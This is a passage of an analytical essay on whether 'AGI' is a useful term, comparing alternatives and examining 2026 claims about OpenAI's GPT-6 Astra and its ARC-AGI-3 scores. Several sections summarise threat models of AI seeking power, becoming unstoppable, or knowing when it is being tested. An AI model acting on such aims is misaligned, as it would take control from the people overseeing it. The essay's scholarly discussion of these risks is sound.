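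The limits are real, but by this argument no machine could be called general either, because every possible machine has limits. People normally use "general" as a comparison. A general practitioner can't treat every disease but treats far more kinds than a heart surgeon does. Carlsen's case is better evidence about performance than about generality, since evolution did not prepare anyone for chess and he learned it anyway. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *The term AGI is almost useless at this point* points out that people designed moon rockets in the 1960s, but no one alone in a room with a notepad could have designed one that worked. How general people are therefore depends partly on whether they have colleagues, libraries and tools.

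Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills, much as Chollet would, but without using people as the standard.

The proposal usefully shifts attention from what a system can already do to what it can learn. But as a goal, it is broader than most versions of AGI, and it has some of the same gaps. Goldfeder and colleagues leave open what counts as useful. They reject OpenAI's definition because testers would have to check an ever-growing set of tasks, but anyone who measures learning speed must also decide which skills to test. According to *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), there is "no canonical distribution of tasks" against which to compare a machine with people. The reply to the No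 Free Lunch theorem does not solve this problem. Only some problems arise in the real world, but people still have to agree on which ones and how much each matters.

### The case for keeping the goal

Researchers can organise themselves around an ambition before they can define it, as those at Goertzel's conferences did. In *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, explains why this can work by comparing AGI to a fuzzy cloud. From far away, people can point at it and understand one another well enough, because every version of it lies in roughly the same direction. She thinks the term was helpful while AI could do only narrow tasks, but fails now because the best systems are inside the cloud, where they satisfy some definitions and fall well short of others.

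Some researchers define the goal more specifically than its critics suggest. Bennett calls AGI a well-established and rigorous field and blames hype for its public image. He would count a system as AGI if it adapts at least as generally as a human scientist, which includes being able to set priorities and to plan and carry out useful experiments. People could argue about borderline cases, but a research group could work towards such a system.

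Salvaggio responds to the claim that AGI inspires ambitious science by arguing that the world has no shortage of ambitious problems, and that computing could help with them. This is true, but it doesn't show that people should work only on particular problems. Building a tool that helps with many of them is also a reasonable ambition, as it was for the inventors of the computer.

The term "AGI" also makes a useful distinction. A company that sells software for reading X-rays and a company that wants one system to do most human work are both AI companies, but investors and regulators have good reason to treat them differently. "General-purpose AI" would make the same distinction with fewer associations, so this is a stronger reason to have some term for it than to keep "AGI".

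Defenders of AGI as a research goal can fairly cite the arrival of general-purpose models in their favour. Toner writes that ChatGPT in 2022 was below human level in most ways but clearly general in a sense that earlier AI was not. OpenAI had an obvious reason to try training one model on a broad mixture of text because it wanted AGI, while a company that wanted only better translation would have had little reason to do so. But the history also supports pluralism, because Google's researchers developed the transformer design behind these models while working on machine translation.

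## Whether the term helps discussion of long-term risk

People who worry about the long-term risks of AI want to know which systems could do enormous harm, and a system might do that without matching people at everything. For example, a system might do all the work of an AI company's researchers, from choosing experiments to writing the code, but be unable to run a household. If it made AI improve much faster, governments would still have good reason to care about it.

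It is unclear whether this system would be an AGI. It fails any definition that requires the ability to do every human task. It might meet a looser one that counts only cognitive tasks, or only what a person can do at a computer, which Scientific American describes as a later narrowing of the term. Several writers on AI risk have proposed terms that depend less on comparison with people.

### Transformative AI

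In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, was about to make AI risk a major priority. Holden Karnofsky (2016), one of its leaders, reasoned in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that a funder should care about how many people a development would affect and how deeply. The biggest changes he could think of were the agricultural and industrial revolutions, so he defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to those. This definition keeps the idea of a historic turning point, which many people associate with AGI, but doesn't require a machine to have any particular human ability.

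Karnofsky added a more detailed definition, which AI could meet in any of these ways:

- It could do all the necessary work of human scientists, without their help, in developing a technology that then drives such a change.
- It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of employing people.
- It could drive the change itself, for example as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

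Fixing the list of jobs at 2016 avoids Togelius's problem that the important tasks keep changing. The surveillance example shows how far the term departs from AGI. A government might watch its whole population with AI that only interpreted recordings. This could change politics profoundly, although Karnofsky left open whether it would be enough to meet the definition.

A definition based on effects is less useful to anyone who wants a warning. If a company builds a very capable system and nobody uses it, the system has no effect, so it is not yet transformative on Karnofsky's shorter definition. People can also weaken the meaning of "transformative" as easily as that of "AGI". Open Philanthropy later published a note explaining that it meant an extremely large change, because others use the word for much smaller ones.

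Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10 per cent or more. He had looked at expert surveys, including Müller and Bostrom's, but thought most respondents had given off-the-cuff answers. He put more weight on long discussions with technical advisers, chiefly Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, close friends of his who were early in their careers. Amodei now runs Anthropic, so Karnofsky evidently chose people who knew the subject. But friends who met through the same movement share influences, and he accepted that they were not a representative sample. He also admitted that his view relied on many undocumented conversations, so outsiders could check little of his reasoning.

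### Comprehensive AI services

Karnofsky's term does not specify what kind of machine would cause the change. Writers on superintelligence usually imagined a single agent with its own goals that would redesign itself to become more intelligent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that AI could become just as capable without anyone building such an agent.

Drexler's alternative is "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each do a job for someone, such as translating documents or designing aircraft parts. One of these jobs is developing new services. He expects AI to take over the many tasks of AI research gradually, with each advance speeding up the rest. The improvement would happen across an industry of tools and people instead of inside one machine that rewrites itself.

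Suppose a hospital wants a program to schedule operations. One service might interpret the request and prompt the hospital to clarify it, another might propose designs, and others might train and test the program before the hospital approved it. The finished scheduler could not redesign itself, because the development tools would be separate from it. In Drexler's own example, a superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but would use it only to turn one text into another.

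Drexler wanted a term that kept the generality of AGI without implying an agent, because he thought people meant an agent when they said "AGI". In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he said that the C in CAIS "does the work of the G in AGI". He was probably right about the people he was arguing with, and his reading fits Pennachin and Goertzel's definition. It fits the later scorecard by Hendrycks and colleagues less well, since a system can score points there without having goals of its own.

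Drexler thought that AI services could still help criminals, flood the market with addictive products, or make it easier to build dangerous agents. But he thought that if AI took this form, the main question would be what people chose to do with it, and that the problem of what AI might choose to do was relatively tractable. In a review of the report four years later, he wrote that his model fitted reality quite well, even though language models were very different from anything he had expected. The fit looks more mixed. Much of AI does reach people as services, but a single language model now does many jobs that he thought were better suited to systems built from more specialised parts, and companies sell the same models as agents.

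### Prepotent AI

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Andrew Critch and David Krueger (2020) argue that AI could cause human extinction without being human-level, general or superintelligent. They focus more on whether people would stay in control, and call AI "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the world in a way that people could not stop. For example, a network of programs that ran the world's power and food supplies might be prepotent if nobody could switch it off without causing a famine, even if none of the programs could hold a conversation.

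The term captures the main reason people fear very capable AI without comparing it to human abilities. Whether it applies depends on people as well as the machine. If a country scrapped its manual controls, the same software could become impossible to stop without having improved.

Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a system obeys a shutdown command, but they can't safely release it to see whether the world could stop it. This makes it difficult to find out in time. Critch and Krueger recognize this problem and list "unrecognized prepotence" among the ways a catastrophe could begin.

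### Advanced, planning, strategically aware systems

Unlike Drexler, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith kept the idea of an AI agent. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he describes systems with three properties. They are very good at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. This model represents fairly accurately what would happen if they gained power over people. He calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

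He chose these properties because his argument needs them. It has six steps, each of which assumes the ones before:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
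4. Some deployed systems will seek power and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion worth.
5. Some of this will grow until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Someone who thought each step 80 per cent likely, given the earlier ones, would put the chance of the catastrophe at

0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26.

A critic can say which number is too high and why. The claim that "AGI will be dangerous" is much harder to argue about in this way, because two people may disagree about the danger, the meaning of AGI, or both.

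Precise terms can still change in use. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's argument but replaces strategic awareness with "situational awareness", which means that a system knows it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. A system might know that it was being tested without understanding what it could gain from power over people, so evidence of situational awareness is not necessarily evidence of strategic awareness.

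### Which terms cover the AI researcher

The table applies each term to the system that automates AI research but cannot run a household.

| Term | What decides | Does it cover the system? |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | Breadth and level of ability compared with people | Only if everyday tasks don't count |
| Transformative AI | The size of the change it causes | Yes, if its research leads to a change as big as the industrial revolution |
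| Comprehensive AI services | Whether AI services cover nearly every task, including developing new services | Not alone, but it could develop the missing services |
| Prepotent AI | Whether people could stop the change | Only if they could not |
| APS systems | Powerful skills, planning and an understanding of power | Only if it also makes plans and understands what power would bring |

Whether each of the newer terms applies to the system depends on facts worth finding out, such as whether engineers could shut it down. Whether the system is an AGI hardly matters here. A regulator who learned that it was not an AGI because it couldn't look after children would have no reason to relax. A government that waited for AGI before taking precautions might act too late.

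### Toner's case for moving on

Toner, who compared AGI to a fuzzy cloud, reached a similar conclusion in 2026. AI's abilities are uneven, so years could pass between its meeting one definition of AGI and meeting another. If it had progressed evenly, it would have met all the definitions at about the same time, and the term's vagueness would have done little harm. As it is, one person may use "AGI" for an existing chatbot with a few tools, a second for AI that could run civilisation without people, and a third for a machine that works exactly like a brain, while all three believe they are discussing the same thing.

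Toner thinks that people use the word to make two kinds of prediction. Some mean that AI will get much better than it is now. They could just say so, or use "superintelligence", which she considers equally fuzzy but still distant enough to be useful. Others mean that at some point everything will change, and she advises them to name the milestone that would cause the change:

- fully automated AI research, which could make AI improve very rapidly
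- AI as adaptable as people, which could cause huge and permanent job losses
- self-sufficient AI, which would no longer need people to supply energy or chips
- AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration, which should change how people treat it

The system that can't run a household has reached the first of these milestones and probably none of the others. The list is therefore more useful than a single term, since each milestone calls for a different response. A labour ministry, for instance, should prepare mainly for AI as adaptable as people. The milestone about consciousness is the weakest, because scientists have no agreed test for it.

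Some of Toner's readers doubted that new words would help. One agreed that "AGI" had become too vague but blamed people who profit from claiming to have reached it, and saw the same thing starting to happen to "superintelligence". Another thought both words were weapons, so agreeing on their meanings would miss the point. Their warning is reasonable for any word that sounds impressive, and companies and the US government have already taken up "superintelligence". It applies less to "fully automated AI research", because it is harder for a company to claim that milestone while it still employs thousands of researchers.

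"Superintelligence" may also be a less distant target than Toner suggests. DeepMind's grid already listed narrow systems that outperform everyone at chess or at predicting protein shapes. As more general systems surpass humans in fields where computers can easily check the answers, people will again argue about how many fields are enough for the term to apply.

### Cotra's milestones

Toner quotes an earlier warning from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, that "bloodless phrases" such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" bore people and mean very different things to different readers. One reader might take "virtually all cognitive tasks" to mean passing every university exam, while another might include winning a frightened patient's trust or noticing that a colleague is about to resign. Both could accept the same definition and still disagree by decades about when a machine will meet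 it.

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) asks whether, if everyone on Earth suddenly died, the AI systems left behind could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely. They would have to repair power stations, mine quartz, make chips and build the robots that do all this. In January 2026, Cotra thought that such a population of AIs might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

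The milestone of self-sufficient AI is closely connected to the danger that concerns Cotra, because AIs that killed everyone before they could look after themselves would soon stop working too. It is a poor warning sign, however, since Cotra accepts that AI could take over the world while still depending on people for physical work. She also expects an ambiguous period in which a few people still do odd jobs and nobody knows whether the machines could manage without them. Even so, the milestone brings out real disagreements. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra debates the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who says that self-sufficient AI may never exist. They argue about robots, profits and the practical knowledge that workers never write down, rather than about the meaning of a word.

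Toner takes the advice further and suggests milestones such as the death of all humans or energy use that grows tenfold every year. These show vividly what someone believes, but they come too late to help anyone decide when to take precautions.

In a later post, Cotra points out that definitions matter more as the predicted date gets closer. If someone expects powerful AI within a few years, a small change in the definition can double or triple the wait. She distinguishes three stages in the automation of any industry:

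- adequacy, when machines can produce something without people, however slowly
- parity, when removing the machines would reduce output more than removing the people would
- supremacy, when removing the people would increase output

Suppose an AI company makes 100 units of research progress a year. Without people it would make 30, a loss of 70 per cent, and without AI systems it would make 20, a loss of 80 per cent, so it has reached parity. (The losses add up to more than 100 per cent because people and machines make each other more productive.) Cotra had earlier defined AI research as fully automated if removing the technical staff would reduce progress by less than 25 per cent, a threshold she calls arbitrary. By that definition, this company is a long way from full automation, even though it has passed parity.

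Cotra applies the stages separately to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, factories and power. A system that can't run a household could reach supremacy in research before robots were even adequate at production. Unlike "AGI", her terms can describe this situation exactly. But they are still hard to apply, because no company would send its researchers home to see whether AI could do the research without them. She thinks AI could reach adequacy in research without anyone noticing.

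Forecasters and companies have begun to use similar terms, including "automated coder" for AI that could take over an AI company's programming and "automated AI researcher" for AI that could also do the research. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a Redwood Research post, raises its author's estimate of the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15 per cent to a little under 30. Readers can tell what the estimate refers to. Even "automated coder" needs care, though, because he expects AI to do very large programming jobs soon, but only when they need few new ideas and people can easily check the results.

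In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, 2025), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan question the search for milestones itself. They argue that if AGI were as momentous as people say, its arrival should be obvious. They expect no obvious break, and think a company's announcement that it has built AGI would give businesses and policymakers nothing to act on. Their argument is convincing for the economy, where companies need years to reorganise around a new tool. It is less convincing for automated AI research, because an AI company could use such a system on its own projects without waiting for anyone else.

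### The complaint that AGI talk hides present harms

Other critics have the opposite worry, that people already talk too much about future AI. In *The Myth of AGI*, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily M. Bender (2025) call AGI a vague promise of endless abundance that helps executives collect billions while avoiding responsibility. They write that claims of AGI are "a cover for abandoning the current social contract". They cite Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who said that people shouldn't worry about emissions from AI because AGI would solve climate change.

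Schmidt's argument would justify almost any sacrifice, because he gives no way to work out what AGI will contribute or when. Some of their other examples have less to do with the term. They criticise California's governor for suggesting that AI could solve traffic problems and homelessness, but he was talking about AI in general. They also say that promises of AGI helped motivate a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives passed. That may be true, but they don't show that any representative would have voted differently without such promises.

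The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, made a more detailed case in 2025. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because such an abstract and absolute goal takes priority over everything else. It argues that earlier promoters of technology had to explain how their product would solve a problem, whereas people who promise AGI can leave the explanation to the future machine. In its view, the promise keeps investment flowing into data centres and gives governments an excuse to wait. AI Now adds that people who warn of extinction also help the industry, by making flawed products look all-powerful.

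Its own historical example suggests the term is not essential. In the 1980s, when hardly anyone used the phrase "artificial general intelligence", the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which promised general advances in AI, drew on fears of Japanese competition, and failed.

AI Now's strongest point is that if AGI is going to transform medicine, teaching and science, the people who build it start to look like experts on all three. A paper in *Nature*, for example, claimed that an automated laboratory guided by AI had discovered more than forty new materials. Two materials chemists then criticised it for missing systematic errors. In Collins and Evans's terms, contributory expertise in machine learning does not bring contributory expertise in chemistry. AI Now wants nurses to have a say in how hospitals use AI, which would make sense however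 far away AGI was.

### Testing the distraction claim

The claim that long-term warnings distract people is partly about cause and effect, so researchers can test it. For each supposed effect of the warnings, such as more hype and investment, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines whether the effect has occurred, whether the warnings caused it, and whether it draws attention away from present harms. The paper suggests a simpler explanation for the investment, that ChatGPT's success both attracted money to AI and made people worry about where AI was heading.

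Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether the warnings change what the public worries about. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited everyone through the survey platform Prolific and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology.

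Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to human existence, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to resemble those of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how big their impact would be.

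If the warnings distract people, those who read about extinction should have given lower ratings to immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The table shows how their ratings of those harms changed. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually take a value below 0.05 seriously. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many, about

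69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5

would pass by luck even if none were true. The last column corrects for this.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | p | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
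| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | under 0.01 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes were increases, and the only one that clearly survived the correction was an increase. The one decrease, in rated impact in May, narrowly missed the usual standard after correction and did not recur in the larger June experiment. The headlines about extinction made people more worried about it, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Overall, participants still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than extinction, and more likely to do so.

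This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim, in which people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias. Hoes made a more cautious claim than the paper's title when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Participants saw five headlines once, and years of news coverage might have a different effect. They also gave most of their answers as separate ratings, so they could worry more about one danger without worrying less about another, whereas people who set budgets or plan committee hearings have to divide limited money or time among dangers.

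The experiments also did not test the term "AGI". Researchers could test it by showing two groups the same headlines about future AI, with "AGI" in one version and "more capable AI" in the other, and then asking participants to divide a fixed budget between present and future problems.

### Funding and legislation

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals, but treats the questions of funding, regulation and whose expertise counts as still open. It also cites researchers who argue that influential plans for governing AI obscure documented harms. Public opinion is weak evidence on this, because a few officials and donors can change their priorities while everyone else stays just as concerned about bias.

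Concern does not reliably lead to action either. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced a lasting public movement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger with their own lives. They report that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, and they tested such messages on 1,063 people. The researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI or try to influence policy, so they know the practical problem well but also have an interest in the answer. If they are right, people who fear extinction would do better to talk about present harms as well.

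The two kinds of work can also overlap. Critch and Krueger expected that fairness, accountability and transparency, which researchers usually study as present problems, could become matters of survival once AI had more power over the world. A regulator that can make a company explain how its software rejects loan applicants will be better prepared to demand explanations from a company whose software does AI research.

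The political record so far is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 after months of public warnings about extinction, still dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and jobs. A few days later, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. But at the international summit Britain held that same week, three of the four discussions of risk concerned catastrophic dangers and only one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said other bodies were already dealing with the present harms. Nobody knows how officials and foundations would have divided their time and money without the warnings.

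## The claims that AGI has arrived

Since 2023, a few researchers and executives have claimed that AGI is already here. Each claim depends on a definition of AGI, which its proponents do not always give.

### Two claims from 2023

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published a paper called *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They had early access to GPT-4 and made up tasks for it in mathematics, programming, law, medicine and other fields. In the best-known task, they asked a text-only version of the model to draw a unicorn by writing code for a technical diagram, and it drew a crude but recognisable one. *Sparks* took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement by 52 psychologists, who described it as a very general ability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience. The paper defined AGI as a system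 with these abilities at or above the human level.

Bubeck and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. It was incomplete by their own definition because it planned badly and could not keep learning from experience after training. They also admitted that their tests were informal. Microsoft had just invested heavily in OpenAI, so it stood to gain if GPT-4 looked impressive, but the AGI clause also gave it a reason not to want AGI declared.

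Later that year, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in *Noema* magazine that AGI had arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser explains Agüera y Arcas's reasoning in the Scientific American article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. A language model is trained only to predict the next word, just as a chess engine is trained only to play chess, but predicting words well takes considerable knowledge of the world. To complete a sentence about why a bridge collapsed, for instance, it helps to know something about bridges. Agüera y Arcas says that "we got AGI when we started to have language" because a system that predicts words well can attempt almost anything people ask in words.

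People with brain damage can lose their language and still play chess or do mathematics, which suggests that human intelligence doesn't depend on language. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models don't separate language and reasoning so cleanly. That is a fair reply, since an AGI would not have to work like a brain.

His definition requires generality but no particular level of performance, so even the first language models, which were barely articulate, meet it. Morris and colleagues, who also worked at Google, rated the chatbots of 2023 as only "Emerging AGI". They and Agüera y Arcas would probably have agreed about what the chatbots could do, but they differed over whether a general but mediocre machine should be called AGI without a qualifier.

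### The exchange in Nature

In 2026 Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks made the case again in the *Nature* article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied with *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, publishing a short version in the same journal and a longer one online. They say Chen and colleagues rely mainly on how well AI does in tests, including the Turing test.

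Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse Chen's group of changing the definition of AGI. They say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that others later weakened it to mean high test scores or economically useful work. But there was no single original standard for Chen's group to abandon. Gubrud, whose 1997 paper contains the earliest known use of the term, already asked whether machines could replace people in industrial and military work, and Pennachin and Goertzel wanted a program with its own worries and feelings.

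The critics also argue that behaviour is poor evidence of intelligence, because very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, and could then do so with new photographs. This did not show that they could reason flexibly about anything else. But the critics cite Legg and Hutter for the original meaning of AGI, and Legg and Hutter measure intelligence entirely by how much reward an agent collects, regardless of what happens inside it.

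Their evidence is better than this argument. In one study, people and language models judged the reliability of news sources and often agreed. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or decline to judge, while the models still gave confident answers. This is a serious weakness in anything people rely on for advice, but a better test could detect it from the model's behaviour, without examining how the model works. The study therefore counts against easy tests more than against testing in general.

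The critics' economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, but that figure partly reflects how slowly companies adopt new tools. They also say language models have no lasting goals, struggle with long chains of reasoning, and need people to set up and check their work. They were describing the models available before September 2026, when OpenAI released one that it said could do professional work with much less supervision.

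### What OpenAI's president said

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The model can operate ordinary software itself. In a video demonstration, it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was asked at a briefing for journalists whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI. He said, "I think it might be about this model," and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

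Brockman said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there," in remarks that Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* takes from The Verge. He left users to decide for themselves. When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that the term was no longer a contractual trigger, a reference to the lapsed clause in the Microsoft agreement. He called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

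OpenAI itself made no formal claim that AGI had arrived. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, points out that the launch materials contain no such claim. The main text of the announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, uses "AGI" only in the names of tests. Some headlines did not distinguish between the company and its president, including Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

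If OpenAI had declared AGI, people could have asked which definition it was using and demanded evidence that Astra met it. The Swiss report *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne*, from Blick, calls the shift to a personal feeling convenient, because nobody can refute a feeling.

Brockman's colleagues gave different answers, which Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, collects from the press. About a week before the launch, Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not quite at AGI but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. Mark Chen, who leads the company's research, said it had covered 80 per cent of the distance. Altman had also recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age. These three men know more about OpenAI's systems than almost anyone outside the company, yet they disagreed within ten days, so knowing a system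 well does not settle whether to call it AGI.

### Whether Astra met OpenAI's definition

According to Blick, Brockman argued that a single system now solves hard scientific problems and also does ordinary office work, through the same screens people use. The standard in OpenAI's Charter is higher, both in how autonomous a system must be and in how much work it must do better than people.

Judging by the launch figures, Astra seems more autonomous than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6 per cent and took about 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes. On AutomationBench, which tests business tasks with many steps, Astra scored 41.4 per cent and Sol scored 18.1. But OpenAI did not include human scores with these results. A score of 41 per cent would be poor if office workers could complete nearly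 all the tasks, but impressive if they could complete only a fifth.

OpenAI has its own benchmark for economically valuable work, GDPval. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* notes that the launch materials gave no GDPval result, which it found odd for a company that defines AGI in economic terms. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs a version of the benchmark that covers 44 occupations. Astra ranked significantly lower on it than Sol had, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

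The firm's general index also makes it hard to say that AGI arrived with Astra. In OpenAI's table, Astra scored 61.2 on the index, Sol scored 60.9, and Claude Fable 5.1, which the rival company Anthropic had released days earlier, scored 65.7. The index doesn't define AGI, but if broad ability is what counts, anyone who thinks Astra qualifies should explain why Sol did not, and why Fable 5.1 doesn't deserve the credit instead. Brockman could reasonably answer that Astra's gains in using a computer matter more than the average, but he would be choosing the measure after seeing the results.

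### Two scores on one benchmark

The most widely quoted evidence for Astra came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that grew out of Chollet's puzzles. ARC Prize, the foundation that owns the benchmark, ran the model with two harnesses and published the scores and costs for both in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
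|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |

A game takes many moves, so the harness has to query the model repeatedly for its next move. With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it selects, like a person who has her notebook but can't remember what she was thinking when she wrote in it. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders can't read, and condenses long conversations so that earlier work remains available.

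Memory affected Astra's score far more than reasoning effort did. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort, 34 points more than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. The two famous scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from runs at different effort levels. The gap between the two harnesses is about 36 points if both runs use maximum effort and about 45 if both use high effort.

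A score of 62.7 per cent does not mean that Astra failed at more than a third of the games, because the benchmark also penalises wasted moves. For each level, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula as

(human moves / AI moves)²,

with a maximum of 1. The human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players. A system that completed every level but needed 26 per cent more moves than that player would score

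(1 / 1.26)² ≈ 0.63.

OpenAI's table compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with that harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol scored 38.3 per cent in July, when OpenAI tested it with retained reasoning and condensed conversations. With those features, the improvement was therefore from about 38 to 99.9 per cent. Both comparisons show a large advance. The second also shows that Constantin's headline goes too far, because Sol would have come close to Astra's result with similar help if the harness alone had produced it.

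Whether the higher score is fair depends on what the harness contributes, because people can build the solution to a particular game into a harness. In an earlier test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game with a harness that people had made for it, and zero on an unfamiliar one. Chollet said during the July dispute that such harnesses should not be allowed, but that general settings available to all of a company's customers were acceptable if testers reported them clearly. OpenAI says its settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. On that basis, 99.9 per cent is a fair measure of what the whole product can do on these games, while 62.7 per cent is better for comparing models from different companies.

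OpenAI also revised several published figures after the launch, which made critics suspicious. According to Live Science, an advance draft for journalists gave the ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6 per cent. The change may have an innocent explanation. ARC Prize's table lists 98.6 per cent at maximum effort and 99.9 per cent at high effort, and OpenAI says it reports the best result at any effort. Picking the best of several runs still slightly inflates a model's score.

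ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels, so it meets the efficiency part of the definition on these games. But the games have fixed rules and cover only a small part of what people can learn. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, praised the model in OpenAI's announcement but wrote in his analysis that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". His disclaimer is more credible because he had already said, when the benchmark came out, that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

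### The responses

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was less cautious than Brockman. A few days after the launch he wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived". He offered no definition or further evidence, as the Mexican magazine Expansión notes. According to Business Standard, he had already said in March that he thought AGI had effectively arrived, which would mean it arrived before Astra. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 graphics processors, and Nvidia makes its money by selling such processors.

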